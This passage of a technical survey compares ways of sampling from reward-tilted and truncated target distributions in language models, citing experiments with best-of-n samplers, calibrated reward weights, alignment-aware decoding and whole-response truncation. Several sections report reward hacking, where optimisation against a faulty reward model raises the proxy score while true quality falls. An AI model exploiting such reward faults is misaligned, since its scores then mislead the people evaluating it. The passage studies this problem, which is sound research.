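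One of their samplers, best-of-Poisson, is nearly exact. It draws one response plus a number of extra ones, with that number drawn from a Poisson distribution, and returns the response with the highest score. If the base model's scores are uniformly distributed, as they approximately are after conversion to percentile ranks, its output distribution is within 0.007 nats of a reward-tilted target. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses by a small model to one summarisation prompt, using a reward model they had made wrong for the highest-scoring responses. As the number of samples grew, the true reward rose and then fell, just as with best-of-n, so near-exact sampling did not prevent the decline. Choosing the strength well did help. When the reward was wrong for only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned β gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with 50 or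 more samples.

Wang and colleagues removed sampling error in one of their experiments on reward hacking. Their target is p(y)^α · exp(w·r(y)) / Z, where w replaces 1/β and α adjusts the temperature of the base model. They used a multiple-choice test about images, where each answer is a single letter, so they could compute the target exactly. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that is right 63.4% of the time, with an artificial reward whose error rate they controlled. A sampler that followed the reward alone was exactly as accurate as the reward, so with a bad reward it did much worse than the unsteered model, and all of that loss came from the target.

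Their remedy is to calibrate the weights on 200 questions with known answers. When w could not be negative, accuracy fell back to about the model's own level as the reward got worse. Allowing negative w made accuracy rise again for rewards that were right less than 40% of the time, because such rewards help identify wrong answers.

A second experiment pooled four small language models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). One model wrote up to 200 candidates, and all four scored them. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

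| Model writing the candidates | One response | Equal weights, highest score | Calibrated weights, sampled | Calibrated weights, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Calibrating the weights, which changes the target, gained 5 to 10 points for the three weaker models. Always returning the highest-scoring candidate gained up to 2.6 points more than sampling, even though it moves the output away from the target. When a problem has one right answer, it helps to pick the best guess, because sampling from the target sometimes returns a worse one.

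### When the target prefers the worse answer

Even with a perfect reward, the reward-tilted target can give a worse response more probability than a better one. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* shows this by comparing two responses under the target:

ln[g(y₁)/g(y₂)] = ln[p(y₁)/p(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

Suppose the reward of y₁ is 1 higher than that of y₂, and β = 0.5. This difference multiplies the odds of y₁ against y₂ by e² ≈ 7.4. If the base model is ten times as likely to write y₂ as y₁, then y₂ is still about 1.35 times as likely as y₁ under the target.

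This follows from the KL penalty. Whether it is a fault depends on why the base model gives y₂ a higher probability. The response may be more coherent or accurate in ways that a learned reward misses, or it may only use more common phrasing.

The paper treats the base model's influence mostly as a bias to remove. Its decoder compares a DPO-tuned model, a, with the same model before that tuning, p, and always chooses the token with the highest ratio a(s | x)/p(s | x). Alone, this rule usually produces degenerate text, because a word that grammar requires is likely under both models and so has a ratio near 1. The decoder therefore considers only tokens whose probability under a is at least a tenth of that of a's most likely token. Performance peaks when this threshold is between about 0.1 and 0.2, so some of the constraint that the KL penalty provides is still necessary.

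In all 24 combinations of model and preference dataset, this decoder had a higher average score from a separate reward model than greedy decoding (before or after DPO), best-of-two, or emulated fine-tuning. Forty people also made 502 comparisons of responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They preferred this decoder's responses to those from greedy decoding of the tuned model 58.7% of the time, and to those from best-of-two 73.5% of the time.

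One case looks like reward hacking. For the smallest Qwen model tuned on the Nectar dataset, the new decoder beat greedy decoding of the tuned model in 84% of comparisons scored by the reward model, but in only 44% of those judged by GPT-4. Results were also mixed for models trained with PPO.

The results show that pushing harder towards the reward often helps, and that a decoder can produce better responses without trying to match the target. They do not show how an exact sampler would have compared, because none of the baselines samples exactly from the reward-tilted target.

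### Truncation over whole texts

The most direct evidence against correcting the error comes from Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*. They compared ordinary top-k and nucleus sampling with the whole-response versions. Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters wrote texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. To approximate the whole-response versions, the researchers ran a Markov chain for 500 steps, with texts from the token-level rule as proposals. They measured quality with MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and gives higher scores to closer matches. These are the scores for the largest model:

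| Setting | Token-level | Whole-response |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.288 | 0.038 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.489 | 0.154 |
| Top-k, k = 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.431 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 0.507 | 0.110 |
| Nucleus, 0.99 | 0.561 | 0.278 |
| No truncation | 0.587 | 0.534 |

With no truncation the two versions are the same distribution, so the last row shows how much scores differ by chance. At most other settings the whole-response version did much worse. Its texts were shorter and more repetitive, and often contained stray symbols or fragments of code. The chain only approximates its target, but scores changed little after the first 100 steps.

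Gareev and colleagues give three explanations, each describing a kind of bad response that has a large W. The most important is probably length. If truncation keeps 95% of the probability at each step, W is about 0.08 for a 50-token text and 7 × 10⁻¹² for a 500-token text. Correcting the token-level rule then multiplies the odds of the short text over the long one by about ten billion. Repetitive loops also have large W, because once a model starts repeating itself, nearly all its probability stays inside the permitted set. More generally, the texts to which a language model assigns the highest probability are often dull or incoherent.

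Kempton and Burrell reply that these results are consistent with their own, which favoured the whole-response versions. They agree that token-level text is more varied at the same k, but argue that it is less varied at the same quality, because the whole-response version can then use a different k. They do not think that equal settings explain the difference in quality, since MAUVE also penalises a lack of variety. They suspect that length matters much more. At some settings the token-level texts were nearly four times as long as the whole-response texts, whereas all the completions in Kempton and Burrell's own quality test had 15 tokens.

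The reply explains the disagreement but does not make the whole-response version attractive, since anyone who sampled from its target would also get short texts. Kempton and Burrell's test measures quality by log-probability, and their theorem already guarantees that the whole-response version has an advantage on that measure at equal variety. Neither group asked people to rate the texts, so the experiments do not show which version readers would prefer at a fixed length.

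Truncation avoids unreliable tokens at each step. Few people would ask for the whole-response target, which amounts to text conditioned on containing no unlikely words.

### Corrections that change only the wording

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* starts from a target that people plausibly want. The target sums an answer's probability over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it, then raises that sum to a power K. The token-level decoder approximates the target by combining K sampled lines of reasoning.

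To test the token-level error, the researchers compared one particle with eight on competitive programming problems, using Qwen3-8B and four lines of reasoning. The sampler resampled 2.74 times per problem on average, which means the weights often became unequal. Both versions produced usable code for 62 problems. The two programs were identical for 41 of these and differed only in variable names or imports for 15. Manual review found that the other six pairs had the same logic. The reasoning has probably determined the algorithm before the decoder starts the answer, so W would vary mainly with the wording.

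Sampling more sets of reasoning did affect the results. It can bring a decoder closer to the target, which averages over all possible sets of K lines of reasoning. It can also change which answer has the most support, whereas the particles could only change how the decoder wrote the answer down. With Qwen3-4B and a limit of 8,192 tokens, going from one set of four to eight sets raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 77.8% to 84.2% but left accuracy on Python programming at 91.5%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the programming score rose from 31.7% to 51.2%. Part of that larger gain probably arose because the decoder returns an ordinary response unless at least two lines of reasoning finish, and more attempts make it more likely that two will finish in time.

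Large differences between distributions often have little effect on task scores. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, compared eight pairs of truncation settings on school mathematics problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For each pair, they calculated an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two samplers. The bound is exact when one setting always keeps a subset of the tokens that the other keeps. The bounds ranged from 0.17 to 0.99, but accuracy never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points within a pair. Some of the distance came from text written after the answer. Both samplers in each pair were also token-level rules, so the comparison did not test the effect of correcting such a rule to match a sequence-level target more closely.

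### Where closer sampling helps

Sampling closer to the target has improved results in some experiments with constraints and combined models. Correcting the weights from masking raised Loula and colleagues' accuracy on database queries by about four points, and Chan and colleagues' particles added about two points when they combined two prompts for sorting words. In these cases a large W is evidence of a good response. A database query gets a small W if the model's preferred continuations kept breaking the syntax, which suggests an earlier mistake in the query. When two competent prompts agree throughout an answer, the answer is more likely to be right. The opening tokens also matter in these tasks, since later tokens can rarely fix a query that starts by selecting the wrong column.

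With truncation, by contrast, a large W mostly means that the text was short or predictable. If the reward is faulty, a large W can mean that the response exploits the fault.

An operator can check which case applies before using particles. The decoder already computes the step normalisers, so the operator only needs to generate a batch of responses to each of several prompts, have people rate them, and see whether responses with larger W get better ratings. For a harmlessness target, the ratings should come from people or an independent judge, because the classifier that steered the decoder would repeat its own errors when rating the responses. The check can miss a large benefit if the rule almost never produces the responses that the target favours, as when none of ten masked responses begins with B.

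Some uses depend on the distribution itself. In the earlier example where every two-bit string except 11 is valid, masking produces 10 too often, which doesn't matter to someone who needs only one valid string. But it biases the results for someone who uses the strings as test inputs for a program, or counts them to estimate how often a model would behave in a certain way, even though every string is valid.
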